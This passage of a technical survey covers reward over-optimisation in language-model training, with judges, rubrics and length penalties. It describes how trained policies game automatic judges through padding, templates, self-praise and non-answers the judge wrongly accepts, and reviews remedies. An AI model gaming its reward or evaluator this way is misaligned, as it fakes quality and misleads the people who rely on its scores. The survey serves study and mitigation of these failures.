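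They also saw the opposite failure when training on instructions with checkable constraints. They first used programs that checked the constraints as the reward, and answers became much shorter as the reward rose. In one case, the model had to write an acrostic of the word "EXAMPLE" and work out how many of 250 Americans would have allergies if one in five do. It wrote only the seven letters, one per line, which passes the check whatever the question is.

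A reward model fixed this problem. An answer that passed the check gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above the average of eight answers from the larger model, and lost half a point otherwise. The 8-billion-parameter model followed 76.5% of instructions after supervised training and 80.2% after training with this reward, compared with 79.4% with a length penalty alone. The checking program and the reward model miss different faults, and an answer now has to satisfy both to earn the full reward.

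### Variety after preference training

Length penalties do not increase variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models lost variety after PPO against a reward model. On summarisation, samples for the same input became much less varied in both wording and meaning, while the loss across inputs was smaller. But the PPO models performed better on inputs unlike their training data.

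Models from different companies now also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. When they asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers fell into two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Someone who asks several chatbots for ideas may therefore get much the same idea from each. But the study tested finished products, which also share much of their pretraining data and are sometimes trained on each other's outputs, so preference training may not be the main cause.

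Two mechanisms could make preference training reduce variety. One lies in the data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour familiar text even when it is no better. Among pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, annotators tended to prefer the one that a base language model found more probable. Suppose the reward model learns this as a bonus of t × log p, where p is the answer's probability under the starting model, and training maximises reward minus k times the KL divergence. The best policy then gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to

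p^(1 + t/k)

Let t be the weight that the reward gives to an answer's familiarity, and k the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Optimal training raises the probability ratio of two equally good answers to the power 1 + t/k, so the ratio stays the same when t = 0. Zhang and colleagues estimated t at about 0.57. With k = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and answers that started at 60% and 40% end at 94% and 6%. A perfect optimiser would produce this shift, because the preference for the familiar answer is part of the reward.

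The other mechanism is the optimiser. When two answers are equally good, policy gradients without a KL penalty make the more likely one even more likely, wherever the reward comes from, as Sinha and colleagues' equation showed. Chang and colleagues' experiment also points to the optimiser, because stock openings appeared even after training on BLEU, which is not based on human preferences.

Kirk and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much each mechanism contributes, because their PPO models differed from the supervised ones in both data and optimiser. Training the same starting model with the same optimiser on two reward models, one of them corrected for the preference for familiar text, would separate the two effects more directly. Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety more than reinforcement learning does. The Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues followed lost most of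 its variety in meaning during that stage.

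## Automatic judges as rewards

An automatic judge is a language model that grades text by following instructions in its prompt. It needs no new preference data, and researchers can change what it rewards by editing the prompt. They now use judges as rewards for tasks such as creative writing and health advice, where no program can check the answer. In one experiment on small talk, the judge compared a model's reply with a human one, as BLEU does. The judge's scores rose, but the trained models' replies never won a comparison with human replies.

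### From a verdict to a number

The simplest judge gives each output a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used whole-number scores from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal, they used the expected score, Σ x p(x), as the reward, where p(x) is the probability the judge assigns to score x. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the reward is 7.1.

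A judge can also pick the better of two outputs. The reward is then the share of comparisons a sample wins against the others in its group. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, which made training about six times slower in the same experiments.

A rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave the judge the prompt, the answer and all the criteria in one message. The judge returned an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion, in a fixed format that a program could read. The program then computed

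reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a judge checks whether an answer to a question about a rash names the likely cause (weight 5), says when to see a doctor (3) and recommends an unsafe drug (−2). An answer that names the cause and avoids the drug but doesn't say when to see a doctor scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

### A judge for small talk

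In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write the next turn in DailyDialog conversations. Splitting the dialogues at every turn gave 76,052 training examples. The model sampled 16 replies to each example, and GRPO trained it on scores from a judge, which was the same 3-billion-parameter model. In separate calls, the judge rated how close each reply was in meaning to the human reply and how much of the human reply's information it contained. Each rating ran from 0 to 1, so the maximum reward was 2.

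They had checked these criteria against human ratings of 50 samples. On style and intention, even Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than the small judge, reached correlations of only about 0.35 with the human ratings, so they dropped both criteria. On similarity and completeness, Claude's correlation with the human ratings was above 0.5, as was the small judge's correlation with Claude's ratings.

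During training, the judge's scores rose to about 1.4 for a model that replied directly and 1.8 for one that wrote out its reasoning first. The table shows the mean log-probability of real human replies and how often two annotators preferred a model's reply to the human one in a blind comparison.

| Training | Log-probability of human replies | Win rate against human replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
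| Judge reward | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |
| Supervised (cross-entropy) | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Latent reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The latent-reasoning method uses no judge. The model samples a line of reasoning z for a conversation x, and training raises the average of log p(y | x, z), where y is the human reply. This average is a lower bound on log p(y | x), because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Part of the gradient is ordinary cross-entropy on the reply, and the rest is a policy gradient that favours reasoning which predicts the reply better than the other samples in its group. Visible reasoning helped with this objective but made the model much worse when the judge supplied the reward.

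The fall in log-probability is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that concentrates its probability on a few replies gives very low probability to all others, including good ones. Supervised training also raises this measure by design. The human comparison is more convincing, but it used only 100 samples per model. Judging from percentages like 47.25%, a tie probably counted as half a win over 200 judgements, so the sampling error would be about 3.5 points. That is too large to separate the two best methods, but chance can't explain a drop from 36.5% to no wins. The experiment covers only one small model, one equally small judge and one collection of conversations.

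The judge-trained models wrote long, over-accommodating replies. One example is a rambling monologue about side worries, and another repeats its agreement and thanks far beyond ordinary politeness. The models also asked needless questions, repeated recent turns word for word, and put alternative replies in brackets.

The consensus argument would predict the bracketed alternatives. A model that can't determine which reply the person gave can include several, and a completeness score doesn't penalise the extra ones. Completeness is a form of recall, and training on metrics that favour recall, such as METEOR, also produced wordy text. GRPO's length bias is unlikely to be the cause, because the training used Dr. GRPO, which removes it.

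BLEU would have penalised most of these replies for their surplus words. Overlap rewards seem to push models towards short stock replies, like the "I see." from Hao and colleagues' model, while judge rewards seem to push them towards long, effusive ones. The comparison is loose because the models differed and the overlap reward may not have caused that short reply. Long replies can also be generic, since repeated thanks and agreement would fit most messages, but Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how generic the replies were.

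### Why patching the reward can fail

They tried to fix the reward by filtering out some of the simpler tricks and adding a term for length, but the model learned new ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this as a general risk. A reward model relies on several superficial features that tend to accompany quality, so correcting for one shifts optimization pressure to the others.

A length term can also change which replies training makes more likely. Suppose four replies have quality scores of 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66, with a mean of 0.69. The 0.70 reply is above average, so training makes it more likely. If the worst reply is short and gets a bonus of 0.08, its score becomes 0.74 and the mean rises to 0.71. The worst reply now has the highest score, and the 0.70 reply is below average, so training makes it less likely even though its own score hasn't changed.

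In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied an existing length correction to stored replies. The correction reversed the direction of training for 18.6% of replies scored by a rubric judge and 11.5% of those given one overall mark. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, the figure was below 1% for both.

Their alternative first calculates each reply's credit from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to replies that have positive credit and are shorter than the average positive-credit reply. With either judge as the reward, Qwen3-4B's responses were 28% to 29% shorter than without length control, and the model kept 99% of its gain on three benchmarks. A language model graded two of those benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that human readers would be equally satisfied.

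### Length in judge-scored benchmarks

If a benchmark's judge favors long answers, training that lengthens answers will appear to improve them. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to estimate the probability that a model's answer to each of 805 instructions beats a fixed baseline model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with its own usual answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

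They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction)

The model term stands for overall quality, the instruction term for how hard the request is, and φ for the effect of length. The corrected win rate is the one the fitted terms give when the length difference is set to zero. If φ is 0.6 and the other terms are zero, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other answer has a win rate of 61% before the correction and 50% after it.

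Length control narrowed the baseline model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with users' votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that dropped furthest in the ranking were open models trained on human preferences, as one would expect if they had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

A developer could exploit the correction by truncating the answers a model does badly on, because the regression would then attribute the losses to their length. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of φ to discourage this. The method also treats the whole effect of length as bias, although extra detail sometimes helps the reader.

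Newer judges differ widely in how much they favor longer or formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, and further pairs that differed only in formatting. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

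| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

GPT-4o and Claude showed no clear preference about length, since the sampling error with 50 pairs is up to 0.14. Most of the judges strongly preferred headings and lists, and controlling for length would not remove this preference. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

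*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges, but it used one set of instructions on one benchmark and warns against generalising. Even a slight length bias can matter in training, because standard GRPO can magnify tiny score differences.

### Rubrics

A rubric should make a judge's scoring less subjective, since it replaces an overall impression with specific questions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the rubric. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76% to 83% of criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed on 92%.

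A criterion that the training judge newly marked as met counted as an error if all three panel models rejected it. On medical questions, the share of errors among newly met criteria, measured every 25 steps, rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge. The rise also occurred when the policy was a larger model, with 14 or 32 billion parameters. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error were much the same. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied the required claim, or were only on roughly the right topic.

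Answers to medical questions became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. Each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the same point about reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, so they added a length penalty.

The panel also compared the original model to the final medical model, which was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

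This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list what an answer should mention much more easily than every way it could be padded, misleading or wrong. However, the panel was instructed to mark down padding and count false claims when judging without a rubric, which accounts for some of the disagreement. People didn't compare the two models' answers, so the evidence that quality fell comes entirely from other automatic judges.

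*Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random part of the rubric at each training step so a policy cannot easily rely on a fixed template. This makes individual criteria harder to exploit but does not add criteria missing from the full rubric.

### Predicting which weaknesses a policy will find

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to a rubric judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The reward was the judge's ordinary score plus 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, with one bias per run.

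The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The timing depended on how the feature related to success early in training. An odds ratio above 1 means successful answers had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
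| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On each task, features that correlated with good answers spread sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the useful content. The layout bias also spread more slowly once the policy had found it. Even when asked for the layout, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

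A blessing fits almost any health question, so a judge's bias can make answers generic even when no reference text is used for scoring. Benchmarks scored by a judge may not show the damage. The model trained to praise itself on the instruction task scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 compared with 8.5.

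In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted before training which of a judge's existing weaknesses a policy would exploit first. The judges checked answers to mathematics problems, and the weaknesses were 14 kinds of non-answer that some of them accepted, such as stray punctuation or a bare claim of being correct. The prediction is a product:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

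Suppose each training step samples 256 responses. If a pattern appears in 2% of them and the judge wrongly rewards it 60% of the time, it receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses and is wrongly rewarded 90% of the time receives about 2.3. The policy should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge wrongly rewards the second at a higher rate.

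Policies exploited a judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Blocking the pattern that had come first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by 10 or 20 steps, and then the policy found another.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it. A verifier fine-tuned for this task was more accurate than its base model (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the base model in only one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had reported that the same verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 steps.

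Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most genuine attempts fail, a non-answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only accepted response in its group, so GRPO gives it a large credit. Early in training, the average credit for an accepted response was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The study used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and the patterns were so rare in its natural output that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. Longer replies would not need to be added, because any group of sampled replies already varies in length. If the account by Lyu and colleagues extends to open-ended text, a judge's bias toward longer replies should be among the first weaknesses a policy learns to exploit, though they did not test this.

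### Stronger judges

Liu and colleagues give the clearest evidence on whether a better judge solves the problem. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, and used those smaller judges to train three language models. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning, the familiar gap between proxy and gold appeared, as training scores became nearly perfect while gold scores fell. Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but every policy had over-optimised by the end of training. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented this.

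Training with judges that reasoned before giving a mark seemed to succeed, because gold scores kept rising too. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one policy trained this way, all of them used the same template, which earned high marks from the gold judge without answering the request. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the template did not help. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to the baseline about 90% of the time. The output was generic in much the same way as BLEURT's hotel review, and the stronger training judge had made the failure harder to detect by automatic scoring. People can also deliberately write text that earns an undeserved score from a judge.

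Newer judges resist many known tricks. Qwen3.8-27B, the most recent judge that Lyu and colleagues checked, accepted each of the 14 kinds of non-answer on at most 1.5% of problems. But it only had to compare a number with a reference answer, which is much easier than judging a conversation. Gandhi and colleagues also found that the tricks their models learned against a weaker judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which they could not afford to use in training. A policy trained against Claude itself might find different tricks.

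## Ways to limit the damage, and what they cost

A better scorer can delay or hide over-optimisation, but does not reliably prevent it. Researchers therefore also limit how far the generator can move from its starting point, add terms to the reward, change the training data, or stop training sooner. Most of these remedies reduce the gain in score, and several cause length problems of their own.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

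The commonest remedy subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained model π moves away from the model it started from, π_ref. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by differentiating this with respect to each output's probability, using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1. At the optimum, r − β(log(π/π_ref) + 1) + λ = 0 for every output, which gives

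π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives one reply a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and they score 0.5 and 0.6. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the second reply. With β = 0.1, the odds of the second reply over the first rise by a factor of e, and the probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54. With β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the first reply's probability falls to 0.01%.

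The larger β preserves useful variety if both replies are good and their scores differ only because of incidental wording. But if the first reply is "I don't know", the larger β still leaves nearly half the answers dull. The penalty also can't restore variety that supervised fine-tuning has already removed, because π_ref is normally the model after that stage.

A weak penalty may preserve even less variety than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, so training can only produce one that the network can represent. Suppose one such policy gives varied answers, 95% of them correct, at a KL divergence of 1, and another always gives the same correct answer, at a divergence of 5. With β = 0.1, the objective is 0.85 for the varied policy and 0.50 for the repetitive one. With β = 0.01,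 the repetitive policy scores higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.94.

The harm from a strong penalty depends heavily on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of β on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and compared them with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions found earlier in training. The table gives results for the largest value, 0.3. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

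| Task and method | Diversity score | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR, KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the starting model's diversity score was 0.91, so a penalty for moving away from that model preserved variety without reducing correct answers. On MathIR, the same penalty prevented most of the learning.

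Sinha and colleagues object that maximising average reward pulls the policy towards one outcome, and that the penalty only counteracts this pull. They instead divide each sample's reward by the sample's probability. A rare outcome then gets a larger reward each time it appears, which makes up for its appearing less often, and the best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. The two replies above would end up with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. This method looks better suited to problems with few possible outcomes than to free text, where thousands of clumsy replies with a BLEU of 0.1 could together take more probability than the few good ones.

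### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. They propose a replacement that doesn't tie the model to its starting point. Their idea is that a scorer's errors are often narrow peaks, where a small change to a text, such as odd formatting, changes its score sharply. Training should therefore prefer flatter regions, and they maximise

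J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward and γ is the strength of the penalty on its gradient. The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same samples. The difference between the two shows which way to move to make the gradient smaller.

They tested this with a deliberately weak judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, saw the correct answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. The trained model also earned rewards for following the requested format. In a control, a program checked the answers instead. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

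| Regularisation | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the smaller model learned to raise its score from the judge by adding surplus brackets and new HTML tags, and the larger one ended up performing far worse than it had at the start. The KL penalty prevented the worst of these failures, but it lowered the smaller model's result by eight points when the scorer was reliable. Gradient regularisation did best throughout. The comparison may favour it slightly, because the researchers tried two learning rates with it and apparently only one with the KL penalty.

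On general instructions, where every method was tuned, gradient regularisation's win rate was 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points higher than the KL penalty's. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so some of that gain could disappear with a different judge.

The extra computation is small. In a related mathematics experiment, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the samples took 7.4 seconds. The greater risk is a scorer whose errors are flat, meaning that small changes hardly affect the mistaken score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could then steer a model towards the error, though they saw no such case. Stock phrases might be an error of this kind, since changing a word or two of a safe reply may hardly affect its score. The experiments measured neither output length nor variety, so they don't show whether this happens.

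The same paper tested resetting π_ref to the current model at regular intervals, typically every 200 steps. In theory, k rounds with penalty β have the same optimum as one long run with β/k, because each round multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β). Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter summariser's win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, the win rate was 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them. The method also needs many more training steps.

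### Length penalties and their side effects

Some scorers barely penalize extra words. In *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model takes a short video and lists the emotions of the person in it, with no fixed vocabulary. The metric groups synonyms using diagrams that sort specific emotions under basic ones, then computes F1 between the predicted and reference groups.

Suppose the reference is "happy, surprised", and "joyful", "cheerful" and "delighted" are in the same group as "happy". The answer "joyful" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Listing all three synonyms gives the same F1. Extra synonyms don't lower the score, and one of them may match where the others fail. When Lian and colleagues trained on this metric with GRPO, the model wrote long lists of redundant emotion words.

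They then multiplied the reward by a factor that starts to shrink once the list has more words (n) than the reference (m).

| Factor when n > m | Value for n = 8, m = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.33 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.14 | 67.60 |

All three factors stopped the overlong lists. An earlier model with the same architecture but no reinforcement learning scored 62.52, so the penalties removed less than one point of reinforcement learning's gain of almost six. That may not be a real loss, because the long lists had helped to raise the unpenalised score. Over three runs each, the factors' average scores ranged from 67.74 to 68.05, too close to rank them. But according to Lian and colleagues, the strictest factor also degraded the reward. The logarithmic factor gives zero reward to any answer of two or more words when the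 reference has only one, because log 1 is zero.

These factors multiply the reward, whereas many length penalties subtract from it, as in R − λ × length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows why subtraction is risky. Suppose four samples of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens all fail a task and score zero. Subtraction gives the shortest failure the highest reward, and GRPO magnifies the difference, which pushes the model strongly towards shorter outputs. Multiplication leaves all four rewards at zero, so the model learns nothing from these samples. When rewards can be negative, multiplication needs the kind of correction that T-Tech used in its production system.

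Their own factor, 1/(1 + α × length / average length in the group), allows longer answers to harder questions. The table compares it with other methods on two mathematics tests, of which AIME 2024 is the harder.

| Method | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH-500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
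| Subtracted penalty, correct answers only | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Multiplied factor | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The fixed limit hurt performance on the hard problems, where the model needed the space, while the subtracted penalty hurt it on the easier test, where it favoured shallow reasoning. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) likewise finds that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance.

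The right penalty depends on whether outputs are becoming too long or too short. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models rewarded for list answers produced lists of more than 100 items, and penalizes this by scaling the reward by the number of items. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) reports that answers became too short, so it penalizes wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct one in their group.

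A model can also learn to follow a length stated in the prompt. *Controlled Diversity* (Schenke and Baumann, 2025) added a sentence to each training question giving the length of its existing answer. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B missed the requested length by 108% on average. One pass of supervised training reduced this error to 7.6%, and three passes reduced it to 6.1%. Further training with PPO raised it slightly, to 7.2%, while a method that combines cross-entropy with preference pairs lowered it to 3.1%. The skill covered characters, speaking time and printed width but did not carry over to word counts. This approach avoids a length reward, but someone still has to choose the length.

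### Several rewards and several reward models

A second reward can cover faults that the first misses, as COMETKiwi did for BLEU in translation and the self-retrieval reward did for captions, but adding more rewards can also lower the score. In an earlier version of the emotion study, *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model scored 63.35 when trained on the metric alone and 66.49 with a format reward added. Adding three more rewards, for the content of its reasoning, lowered its score to 59.53, below the 62.52 it scored without reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute the fall to interference between the rewards. Noise in one of the three may also explain part of it, since that reward relied on another model's preferences and lowered the score when used alone.

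An ensemble uses several scorers for the same quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores cautiously. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one version that takes the lowest score and another that lowers the reward when the models disagree.

Suppose three reward models score a stock reply 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and all score a specific reply 0.6. The stock reply has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.60. Using the lowest score instead reverses the order, 0.2 against 0.6. Subtracting the variance from the average also reverses it, because the stock reply drops to 0.56 and the specific reply stays at 0.60. If all three models score the stock reply 0.9, no way of combining the scores will correct the ranking.

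Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent several kinds of exploitation, because every member made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. A preference for length that comes from the shared comparison data would probably remain in both kinds of ensemble.

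Separate pretraining also takes more compute than the alternatives. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one network with several output layers, small add-on modules for each member, or averaging the members' parameters into a single model. In the first two, the members share most of a network, which makes shared errors more likely. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that combining members cautiously helps most when the preference labels are noisy, which is when the members' errors are least likely to coincide.

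### Rewards for diversity

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a method called Darling that, unlike these remedies, rewards variety directly. A trained classifier groups the samples for one prompt by meaning, and a sample gets a higher reward if it differs from the others. The reward multiplies this diversity by quality, for much the same reason that length factors are multiplied.

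For example, a sample's diversity could be the share of the other samples that differ from it in meaning, and its reward could be quality multiplied by diversity. If three of four metaphors for time are about rivers and one is about a weaver, each river metaphor has a diversity of 1/3 and the weaver metaphor has a diversity of 1. With a quality of 0.9 for each river metaphor and 0.7 for the weaver, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.7. Nonsense with zero quality gets no reward, even if it differs from every other sample.

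On five benchmarks, Darling produced outputs that were both better and more novel than those from training on quality alone. On tasks with checkable answers, it also raised accuracy, both for single attempts and for several attempts at the same problem. The paper attributes this to better exploration, since a model that keeps trying different answers has more to learn from. If so, increasing variety need not lower quality, at least while the model still has better answers to find. In captioning, however, accuracy fell when Wang and Chan asked for variety among seven captions.

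*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares other designs. DivPO applies DPO to preference pairs chosen for variety among answers above a quality threshold. DQO rewards a group of answers for its diversity but gives every answer the same reward, so an unusual answer gets no more reward than the duplicates. The paper's own method, MoDA, trains the model with explicit tokens that each produce a different kind of answer.

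These rewards compare answers to a single prompt, so they don't stop a model from giving the same varied set of stock replies to every prompt. Preventing that would require comparing across inputs, as in the self-retrieval reward.

### More references and negative examples

Adding references reduces the pull towards consensus text if the metric rewards the best match. The number needed depends on how varied human answers are. If 20% of people would give a particular reply, one reference contains it 20% of the time and five references 67% of the time. If only 2% would give it, five references contain it less than 10% of the time, and it takes 35 to pass 50%. Five captions per photograph therefore cover much of what people write, but for open conversation, collecting enough human replies soon becomes too expensive.

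Negative training needs no new human text. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, monitored a chatbot's replies during training and counted how often each exact reply appeared among about the last 12,800. When a reply's share passed a threshold, they lowered its probability and took an ordinary cross-entropy step on the human reply. That step serves the same purpose as cross-entropy in the mixed loss for summaries. The table shows the most common reply's share of all test replies.

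| Data | Before | After | Human replies | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 37.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| OpenSubtitles | 20% | 0.6% | 0.47% | 70.8 | 75.7 |

The most common reply became about as rare as in human conversation, with a small rise in perplexity. Raters compared 300 pairs of replies per data set. On Switchboard, they preferred the new model 36.4% of the time and the old one 18.3%, with ties for the rest. On Ubuntu, the figures were 21.3% and 14.0%. On OpenSubtitles, they were 22.6% and 19.0%, a difference of about 11 replies that could be chance, though He and Glass describe the margin as significant on all three data sets.

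The method also disrupted reply length. Every negative example ends with the end-of-text token, so training lowered that token's probability too, and the model began to write long, ungrammatical replies. Removing the token from the negative updates made replies extremely short. He and Glass settled on giving the token a tenth of the normal negative update.

More varied replies were not always more relevant. When someone mentioned that two dogs had short hair, the old model answered "I don't know" and the new one "I'm going to try to get it". Counting exact repeats also fails to detect a model that rotates through paraphrases of one dull reply. Before negative training, these models had been trained only with cross-entropy, so whether negative training could counteract a BLEU reward that keeps rewarding stock phrases is untested. Where human replies are available, likelihood-based training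 on them avoids that conflict, and in small talk it worked far better than a judge reward.

### Stopping early and measuring separately

The easiest remedy is to stop training before the damage occurs. In Ackermann and colleagues' unregularised run, the judge's score kept climbing long after accuracy on the test problems had peaked. Regularly scoring held-out problems with the program would have shown when to stop. The training reward can't show this, and neither can a held-out set scored by the same judge.

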